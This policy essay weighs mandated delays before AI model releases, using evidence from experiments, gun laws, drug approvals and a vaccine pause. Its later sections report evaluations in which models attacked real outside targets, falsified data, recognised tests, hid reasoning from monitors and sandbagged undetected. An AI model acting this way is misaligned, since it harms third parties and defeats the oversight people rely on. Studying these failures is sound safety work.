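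Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also compared the new version with the old one in an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

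The company launched the update, choosing favourable numbers over what it called the testers' "subjective flags". It later admitted that this "was the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and user data.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Unlike NASA and the FAA, OpenAI could reverse its mistake, though not for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

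The episode also shows a limit of staged release. The A/B test was an early stage, and it gave false reassurance because it measured whether users liked the model's answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer trial would have helped only if OpenAI had also looked for signs of harm.

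OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline or a rival's launch. That does not rule out pressure, since a company has little reason to volunteer such a detail and Columbia's managers sincerely denied being under any. But the people who wanted to launch had favourable data, and ordinary trust in that data is enough to explain why it outweighed the testers' hunch.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user data looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. When it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it had internal test results and did not have to rely on testers' hunches, so the decision did not fully test its promise to act on qualitative evidence.

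## What imposed delays and deadlines have done in other fields

Experimenters can test how delay affects decisions on a small scale by making some people wait before they choose and letting others choose at once. Nobody can run that comparison on a past decision such as the launch of Challenger. Governments have also imposed waiting periods on gun buyers and deadlines on drug regulators, and researchers have tried to measure the effects.

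### Cooling off after an unfair offer

A cooling-off period is a delay meant to let emotion or pressure subside before someone makes a choice or the choice becomes final. Economists often test its effects with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so a player who turns down a low offer gives up money to punish the person who made it.

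Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University play the ultimatum game in pairs. One player offered the other a share of €10, and if the responder rejected the offer, neither got anything. Half the responders answered immediately and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The other half filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their answer by about ten minutes. Nobody who answered immediately accepted an offer of €1, but 66% of those who waited did. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16% to 75%. The delay had no significant effect on higher offers. Each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer, so the exact percentages are unreliable even though the difference is large.

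The questionnaires contained puzzles or questions about favourite colours or social justice. The subject made no significant difference, so any short distraction seems to have been enough.

Accepting €2 is better than getting nothing, but the responders' calm also made unfair offers profitable. A proposer would have earned the most by offering €5 to someone who answered immediately and €1 to someone who waited. Similarly, companies might take more risks if a government always let public anger fade before setting the penalty for an accident.

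*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports that a longer delay, of 24 hours, had a smaller effect in an online experiment with 1,250 participants. Proposers could split ten units equally or keep eight. After the responders had answered, they learned that they could change their answer the next day. In one version each unit was worth €1 in cash. In the other it was a ticket in a lottery with six prizes of €500, which had the same expected value but made the stakes feel higher.

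When the units were worth cash, refusals of the unfair offer fell only from 43% to 39% after the wait. When they were worth lottery tickets, refusals fell from 28% to 21%, a statistically significant drop. Most people who had refused refused again a day later, 31 of 40 in the cash version and 20 of 31 in the lottery version.

The two experiments differed in length and setting, so their results are hard to compare directly. Another difference is that Grimm and Mengel delayed people's first answer, whereas Oechssler and colleagues asked people to reconsider an answer they had already given. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have been reluctant to change their answers. Executives who choose a launch date on the first day of a waiting period might be just as reluctant to change it. A company could reduce this risk by waiting until the end of the period to set the date.

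### Time to think about a known choice

Delay can also help people who are not angry. In Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), *Waiting to Choose*, 122 online workers divided a set of tasks between two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off usually meant having to do more of them in total. Some workers chose right after reading the rules, while others had to wait an hour first. The workers who waited assigned 17% more tasks to the first period, and so had less work overall. They put every task in the first period in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for those who chose right away.

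A third group also waited an hour but learned about the choice only at the end, and they chose much like the workers who had not waited. The wait helped only when people knew about the choice in advance and could think about it.

The experimenters repeated the test in a laboratory, where participants could not talk to one another or look anything up, and found a similar effect of 14%. They also gave everyone a short puzzle test afterward, on which people do better if they check their first answer. Those who had waited scored no higher, which suggests that the wait made them think harder about the task choice but did not make them more careful in general.

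Imas and colleagues also worked with a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for one bag of flour, and its value grew by one bag for each day they kept it, up to five bags. Of the customers who could use the coupon the day they got it, 25% took the single bag at the first opportunity, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day before it became valid. The experimenters caution that they had less control in the shop than in the other two studies, so they could not rule out every other explanation.

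These findings suggest that a company should give executives the available test results and the list of options early in a waiting period, even if some tests are unfinished. If executives first see them on day 59 of a 60-day wait, the first 58 days may do little to improve their judgement.

### Waiting periods for handguns

A law that delays the delivery of a gun gives an angry or suicidal buyer time to calm down. State waiting periods in the United States range from 3 to 14 days, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The wait also lets the police check whether someone is buying the gun for a person who may not legally own one.

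*Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses every change in state waiting-period laws since 1970 to estimate that the laws reduce gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by up to 11%. According to MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017), existing laws prevent 750 gun homicides a year, and extending them to every state would prevent another 910.

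States choose their own gun laws, and a state that introduces a waiting period may be changing in other ways that reduce violence. Luca and colleagues therefore also studied the federal Brady Act, which imposed a wait of a few days on some states from 1994 to 1998 but exempted others. *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017) reports that gun homicides fell by an average of 17% in that comparison as well, and gun suicides by about 6%. The agreement between the two methods strengthens the case that waiting periods reduce gun deaths. However, the Brady Act also required background checks, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the wait.

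Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after each took effect. For waiting periods, its central estimate was a 1% fall in gun homicides, with a 95% range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the earlier estimate of a 17% fall. For gun suicides, the central estimate was a 2% fall, and the range also included zero.

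Other researchers have more confidence in the effect on suicide. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides. *Trends and Disparities* also describes the evidence on suicide as stronger than the evidence on homicide, and reports that waits of two to seven days seem to work best. If so, longer waits are not necessarily better, perhaps because a sudden impulse to use a gun usually passes within a week.

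### From impulse to committee decisions

AI executives rarely decide to release a model in anger. They may be under pressure from a rival's launch, and that pressure does not fade in a week as an impulse does. It could even grow during a 60-day wait, because the rival may take more of their customers. A committee may also start out less angry than one person would, which would leave less anger for a delay to reduce. Oechssler and colleagues cite evidence that groups are more willing than individuals to accept unequal offers.

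The coupon study is more relevant to a committee, because executives may also be tempted by a quick reward. A company that releases a model this month gets the revenue now, while the harm from an accident might come a year later. Having time to picture that accident could make the executives more patient. But the customers in Bukavu kept all the extra flour they got by waiting, whereas outsiders would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model, so executives who thought carefully about the company's own interests could still release it.

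A cooling-off period may be more useful to officials who respond to an accident. A law could require them to confirm any emergency order, such as the one that suspended Fable 5, a few days later, once the first alarm had passed. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so the public would lose no protection.

In all of these experiments, people had the relevant facts before the wait began. But an executive who does not know whether a model is safe cannot find out by thinking alone.

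### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drug regulators face a problem much closer to that of deciding whether to release an AI system. They judge a company's own evidence about a product that could help or injure many people, and some of its dangers appear only after the public starts using it. An application to sell a new drug can run to 100,000 pages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can limit its approval to a particular dose and illness and require warnings, much as an AI company can release a model with some functions switched off.

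After critics in the 1980s and early 1990s complained that the FDA was too slow, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and the agency aims to decide by set dates. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law forces the FDA to meet its dates, but Congress has to renew the fees periodically, so missing the dates often could put the agency's funding at risk.

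In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. These drugs included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" (quoted in CTV News, *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

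The FDA also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them and published new figures, but said the agency's own records contained errors too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the revised study covered 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005. About 15% of them later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of other drugs. That is about 13 of the 88 drugs, rather than the 4 or 5 expected at a 5% rate. Reclassifying a few drugs could therefore change the result considerably, which helps explain why the two sides argued over individual records.

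Even with perfect records, the deadline might not be the cause of the pattern. Reviewers may take longer over drugs with worrying data, and those drugs would then be more likely to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tried to address this by matching similar drugs and covering more years. They again found that approvals piled up just before the deadline, and that these approvals more often led to withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

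Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that when a deadline is near, the agency may cut short the last part of its work, such as writing the label and planning how to manage the drug's risks. A drug may then reach patients with too high a dose or without a warning about a dangerous combination, even if the FDA was right to approve it. An AI company that rushed the last week before a launch could make similar mistakes with its filters, user limits and monitoring.

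Carpenter and colleagues also point out that an agency's missed deadline is immediately visible to everyone, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. An AI company that postpones a launch faces the same imbalance, because its investors learn of the delay that day but nobody may ever find out about any accident it prevented.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the second study in *Time Enough for Safety*, and other economists have cited their comment as evidence that the findings may not be robust. The statutory deadlines may well have made some approvals less safe, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

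These studies also concern deadlines, which set the latest date for a decision, while a waiting period sets the earliest. They support the view that people make worse decisions when they rush to meet a date, but they do not show that reviewers would use extra time well. A waiting period could also create a new deadline. If the law let companies use a model for AI research after 60 days, as under the proposed 60-to-90-day rule, managers might plan around day 60 and regard any further testing as a delay.

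### Deadlines that regulators set themselves

Officials may also hurry to meet dates that nobody has imposed on them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers thousands of drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than twice the average for the other months. In the United States, approvals were also about 45% more common in the last ten days of a month than in the other ten-day periods. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while approvals in the Asian countries rose in the week before Lunar New Year but not before Thanksgiving.

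Official targets do not explain these patterns. The American and European agencies have different time limits, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before a natural break. The December rush was larger in years when an agency had approved few drugs in the preceding months.

Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reported side effects, including more deaths and hospital stays. The economists found that the December drugs were no more novel or complex than the others, which suggests that agencies had not just left the hardest cases until the end of the year. They also found no sign that companies timed their applications to arrive in a hurried month. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure, because doctors miss some cases and popular drugs attract more reports. But the pattern was consistent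 across countries, which makes it harder to blame one agency's rules.

One explanation for why hurried officials approve drugs instead of rejecting them is that the public often judges an agency by its number of approvals, and drug companies and patient groups usually press for approval. This explanation also fits AI companies, where the number of launches is similarly easy to count.

A law that relieved competitive pressure would therefore not remove other reasons to rush. Executives might still want to finish a model before a conference, the end of a quarter or a holiday, much as NASA's managers worked towards a launch date for Node 2 that they had chosen themselves. Cohen and colleagues suggest that drug agencies could spread approvals more evenly over the year or set up a "holding tank", in which officials would review some of the drugs from a busy period again before giving final approval.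 An AI company could copy the second idea by having a separate team recheck any model that executives approved in the last days before a planned launch.

### Faster access and the harm from haste

Sick people can die while they wait for a drug, so a slower agency is not necessarily safer. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they call this a rough calculation and could not measure how many people benefited from the drugs. They add that if regulators are generally too cautious, rushed approvals could help patients overall despite the extra side effects. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* makes the same point about statutory deadlines.

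A deadline can save lives overall even if the rush to meet it causes some deaths. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new drug saves 1,000 lives a year and a deadline brings it to patients 14 months earlier, saving about 1,170 people. Suppose also that the FDA hurries the label and sets the dose too high, and 300 patients die as a result. The deadline still saves more people than die from the error. But one more month of work on the label could have prevented those 300 deaths, while about 80 people would have died waiting for the drug.

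The best policy in this example is a fast review with extra time at the one stage that needs it. In AI, that could mean delaying a launch by two weeks to finish a monitoring system, rather than by three months. The comparison has limits, because a drug mainly harms the people who take it, while an AI model can harm people who never chose to use it. This is a reason to accept more delay for models than for medicines with similar benefits.

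### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

Regulators can also pause a product after it has reached the public. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors stop giving Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. The agencies knew of six women, aged 18 to 48, who had developed a rare kind of blood clot along with a low level of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One of the women had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the known rate was about 0.9 cases per million doses.

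The agencies wanted time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. The CDC's outside advisers met the next day but put off a vote because they had too little information.

By 23 April, the agencies had confirmed 15 cases among roughly 8 million doses, including three deaths. The known rate had doubled to 1.9 per million. All 15 patients were women, most under 50. The rate was about 7 per million for women under 50 and below 1 per million for older women. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, and the agencies lifted the pause the same day with a warning about the clots.

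The ten-day pause in vaccinations was productive because information kept arriving. Some recently vaccinated people were still developing symptoms, and doctors now knew what to look for. An AI company that suspends a model can learn this way only if it has kept records of what the model did, or if outsiders can still find and report the damage.

The pause also did relatively little harm, because two other vaccines were available and Johnson & Johnson had supplied only a small share of the doses used by then. It did more harm to people who were hard to reach twice, since this vaccine needed only one dose.

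The pause's effect on public confidence is harder to judge because it coincided with a decline in demand. The number of Americans vaccinated each day peaked in mid-April and then fell. Critics blamed the pause for frightening people away from vaccines in general, but many of the keenest people had already had a dose by then, so the number would probably have fallen anyway. Defenders argued that people trust a vaccine more when officials respond openly to a danger.

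The ten-day pause gave officials enough information to warn the people most at risk, but they still had to watch for new cases after it ended. In May 2022, after more cases and deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

How much people could learn during a delay varied widely between these cases:

| Case | Delay or deadline | New information meanwhile | Did outcomes improve? |
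|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel: reply to an unfair offer | First answer delayed about 10 minutes | None | Responders accepted far more low offers |
| Oechssler and colleagues: reply to an unfair offer | Chance to revise the answer after 24 hours | None | Fewer refusals with lottery tickets; little change with cash |
| Imas and colleagues: tasks and flour coupons | Choice delayed by an hour or a day | None about the choice itself | Yes; people made more patient choices |
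| Handgun purchases | Delivery delayed by days | Sometimes the result of a background check | Probably fewer suicides; effect on homicides disputed |
| FDA review dates | Decision due within 6 or 10 months | Possibly less discussion at the last stage | Faster access; probably more safety problems, but disputed |
| Year-end and month-end drug approvals | Informal deadlines; no added delay | No extra evidence from the rush | More reported side effects; overall effect on patients unclear |
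| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Vaccinations stopped for 10 days | Nine more cases and a clearer picture of who was at risk | Better warnings and treatment advice; effect on confidence disputed |

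## What can be learned about a model in the time a delay buys

An AI company that holds back a new model has no reports from the public to study, unlike the officials who paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. It learns only what its staff and a few outside evaluators find by using and testing the model. They find some faults within hours but might not find others in a year.

### Option value

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that someone could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, but people may learn over time how much the untouched land is worth to them. Waiting therefore has some extra value, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. OECD guidance gives three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty, irreversibility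 and a chance to learn more.

Suppose a company would earn $200 million by releasing a model, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would do $2 billion of harm. Releasing it now is worth $200 million − 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million on average. If the company could first run a perfect test and cancel a flawed model, it would earn $200 million in 95% of cases and nothing in the rest, or $190 million on average. The test is therefore worth $90 million, and the company should wait for it if waiting costs less than that. But if the executives would release the model whatever the test showed, the test is worth nothing and the company has no reason to wait for it.

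A company that keeps a model's weights can withdraw the model, so a release is less final than building on a wilderness. Knowledge is harder to take back, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. This suggests that delaying new research can preserve the option of not acquiring the knowledge, which delaying a release does not do because the research is already done.

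### How long a hold should last

A simple model shows what the best length of a hold depends on. Suppose an AI system has a probability p of containing a serious flaw, which would do harm H after release. Current tests could reveal a share d of such flaws, and testers find those at a rate k per day. Each day of waiting costs c. If finding a flaw is enough to avert the harm, a hold of t days is worth

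pHd(1 − exp(−kt)) − ct.

Each day of testing averts less expected harm than the day before, because the testers are more likely to have found the flaw already. The company should stop when another day would avert only as much expected harm as it costs, which gives

best hold = (1/k) × ln(pHdk/c) days,

or zero if that number is negative.

Take p = 0.05 and c = 1, so that a day's delay is the unit of cost. With k = 0.1, testers have about a 10% chance each day of finding a detectable flaw that they have not yet found. These figures are invented, but they show how the parts of the formula interact:

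| Harm H | Detectable share d | Rate k | Best hold | Chance of catching a flaw if there is one | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 18 days | 50% | 32 |
| 20,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 41 days | 59% | 549 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None | 0% | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 23 days | 9% | 67 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 days | 55% | 43 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 22 days | 80% | 58 |

Making the harm ten times larger adds only 23 days to the best hold, because by then the testers have found most of what they can find. If they find nothing in 41 days, the chance that the system is flawed falls from 5% to about 2.1%, and waiting forever would hardly lower it further. Better tests, shown in the last row, improve the result more than doubling the speed of the old tests does.

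If the harm in the example is 2,000, the losses from a fixed 60-day wait about equal its benefits. If the harm is 20,000, a 60-day wait is only slightly worse than the ideal 41 days, while a 14-day wait gives up about a fifth of the possible gain. A legislature that fears very large harms should therefore worry more about setting the period too short than too long, provided the tests can find the flaw.

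The best delay for a company may differ from the best delay for the public. If the company expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm in the first row, its best delay would be zero days instead of 18.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses a stopping rule like the one in Bostrom's model of superintelligence, but here the risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If that risk never falls below some minimum, the rule is to deploy eventually, no matter how dangerous the system is.

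The formula for the best hold omits false alarms, which would lengthen the average hold by almost a day if a tenth of sound systems each needed ten extra days to clear one. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival's launch increases the loss from each further day, that a repair fails or introduces a new flaw, or that internal use causes harm during the hold. Nobody has measured p, d or k for a frontier model. A legislature could not use the formula to calculate a waiting period, but it could ask companies which flaws they expect to find in the extra days, and how.

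### What a clean test result can rule out

Testers often see no failures, but the model may still fail in some runs. If it fails in a fraction q of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a plausible upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs, and call this the "rule of three".

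After 10,000 test runs without a failure, a model could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If customers ran it a million times a day, it would fail 300 times a day at that rate. To be reasonably sure of less than one failure a day, the company would need about three million test runs without a failure.

Automated test runs depend more on computing power than on calendar time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip. That would take 100 chips about 83 days, or 2,000 chips about four. A rule that sets only the length of a delay therefore doesn't determine how much testing a company does.

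OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, to see how Astra would handle them. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none at the highest level, which is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, such behaviour could still occur in up to 55 of every million tasks, even if the monitor never missed a case.

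The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed weak systems nearby that the models were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these systems in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort, and Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain simulations, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. More runs of OpenAI's test would not have revealed this problem, because Astra passed it.

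On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not show reliability in other settings.

### How long outside evaluators have had

Outside evaluators have usually had between a few days and three weeks to test recent models, according to the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing time | Source |
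|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
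| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

miclchen's list calls for some caution, because an AI model did the research and a person checked only parts of it. Many companies also don't disclose how long evaluators had, and the version they test can differ from the one the company releases. Still, none of these evaluations lasted the 20 business days that the European code considers appropriate. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems.

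Apollo first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and decided not to give a formal assessment. It had found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo therefore doubted that it could learn much "without substantial further experiments" (quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*), which it expected to take significant time. A longer delay would have helped, because Apollo knew what it wanted to do next.

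The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but the testing period was too short to complete tests of whether Astra would do so while working as an agent. The institute therefore made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were also missing from what OpenAI's system sent the evaluators. This problem had little to do with time, and OpenAI could perhaps have supplied the summaries without delaying the launch.

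### The UK institute's July runs

Four days of testing can be enough to reveal a common problem. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity exercises with several models. According to OpenAI, the agents were supposed to break into three connected simulated networks, and their instructions put several other systems off limits. The institute had turned on live internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters to measure the model's full ability.

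In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real harm, according to its technical report as quoted by Willison. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

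Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. At that rate, 30 runs would have had a 92% chance of revealing the problem. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, all 122 runs would have had only about a 1% chance. The 8% is an average over several models, so it does not give the rate for any one of them.

The test conditions mattered as much as the number of runs. Agents on a sealed network could not have contacted real people, however long the institute tested them. Looking for the same behaviour on a simulated internet would have been safer, but the agents might have known it was simulated. Even after the July runs, the institute was unsure how far the agents had recognised that they were dealing with real people.

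### Evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra

Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises that it is being tested. By July 2025, researchers had shown that frontier models could often tell tests from real use, according to *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests might behave well in every evaluation and differently afterwards.

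Apollo had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days, and could read its reasoning on only two of them. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, 41.1% of Astra's samples at its second-highest effort setting included a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

Astra behaved well in most of these tests. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs that included a warning about the harm false data would cause. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the awareness and the short testing period.

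Apollo's statement largely supports Rodriguez's account that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, although Apollo was commenting only on its own tests. The statement also shows a limit of the rule of three. If Astra behaved well because it recognised the test, 20,000 clean runs put no upper bound on how often it would misbehave elsewhere, and more runs of the same test would not change that.

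OpenAI found less awareness of being tested in its replay of employees' coding tasks. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. The replays were fairly realistic. An AI judge asked to pick the real conversation from a pair chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In cases where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

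This is better evidence that Astra had improved, but it only covers awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that a monitor was reading it. In another experiment, OpenAI told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment does not show that Astra would deceive unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

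A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort bad results too. The UK institute's hacking exercise was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of danger. But models from other companies had earlier wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then attacked, so Astra might make the same mistake.

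METR (2026) had anticipated this difficulty in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models could have learned to evade detection. Astra's improved results could reflect either such evasion or a real improvement in behavior.

### More days, better methods or wider use

Extra days are most useful for finding common faults that testers know how to look for. Dangerous skills are often quick to find because a single success proves that a model has them. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without their help. It took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some security protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Failure in those 41 hours would have proved much less, because Astra might still have succeeded with better tools or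 more time.

A few weeks can also be enough to develop a test based on a real incident. OpenAI built its test with the planted systems after the Hugging Face incident, and the UK institute based its simulated exercise on recent real attacks. Both had results for Astra by early September. A company that held back a model for the same weeks without developing new tests would have learned little about these faults.

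Testing a model that might hide its intentions depends more on better methods than on extra time. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot show whether training has merely taught a model to evade its monitor, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo also wants deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activity inside the model instead of its written reasoning. Nobody knows how long this research will take, so evaluators might have no better tests at the end of a 60-day hold than at the start.

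Supporters of staged release are right that wider use is better at exposing rare faults. A laboratory that ran a model 10,000 times a day would see a one-in-a-million failure about once every hundred days, while customers who ran it a million times a day would see about one a day. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, a think-tank article, treats the chance that some dangers appear only in real use as a reason to regulate earlier, before a model exists, rather than to release it and see. Whether wider use is an acceptable way to learn depends on how much damage the first failure would do. A company can learn from its customers that a coding tool sometimes deletes the wrong file, but it should not rely on them to find out whether the tool will attack a hospital.

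## How competition and investors change release decisions

Another month of testing can be in the public's interest but not the company's, because a rival can use that month to win customers. Executives may then release the model even when they fully understand a danger it poses.

### A two-company game

Suppose two companies each have a new model that needs more testing. Each must decide whether to hold its model or release it without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what the outcome is worth to company A and then to company B, in arbitrary units:

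| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies after the Hugging Face incident. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, had called for companies to coordinate a slowdown "to survive".

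A law could change the outcome by fining any company that released early. A fine of 2 would lower the value of releasing alone from 4 to 2, and of releasing alongside the other company from 1 to −1. Both companies would then hold and get 3 each. Any fine above 1 would work. The companies would not have to trust each other, as long as they expected the government to enforce the law.

A third company outside the law, perhaps a foreign one, could undermine this result. Suppose it has a probability q of releasing a comparable model during the hold, which would leave the other two with nothing. Holding is then worth 3(1 − q) on average to each of them. An unrestricted race is worth 1 to each, so they would still prefer the law as long as q is below two-thirds. Above that, they would have good reason to lobby for repeal. A law therefore doesn't have to cover every developer, but it does have to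 cover most of those that could catch up during the hold.

Companies also face the same choice with each new model, which can give them a reason to hold even if no law requires it. Suppose each company holds until the other releases early, then releases early in every later round. A company that releases early first gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, holding is the better choice when d is more than one-third.

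That condition is easy to meet only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. They can see a public release, but not a rival's internal use of a model. The arrangement also fails if executives believe the next model will decide the race, because they would then have no later rounds to lose.

The numbers in the table also assume that a company profits from releasing a model too early. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. If he is right, releasing alone might be worth only 2. Each company would then hold if it expected the other to hold, but would still release if it expected the other to release. Reassurance between the companies could be enough to get both to hold, without a fine.

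### Races between several teams

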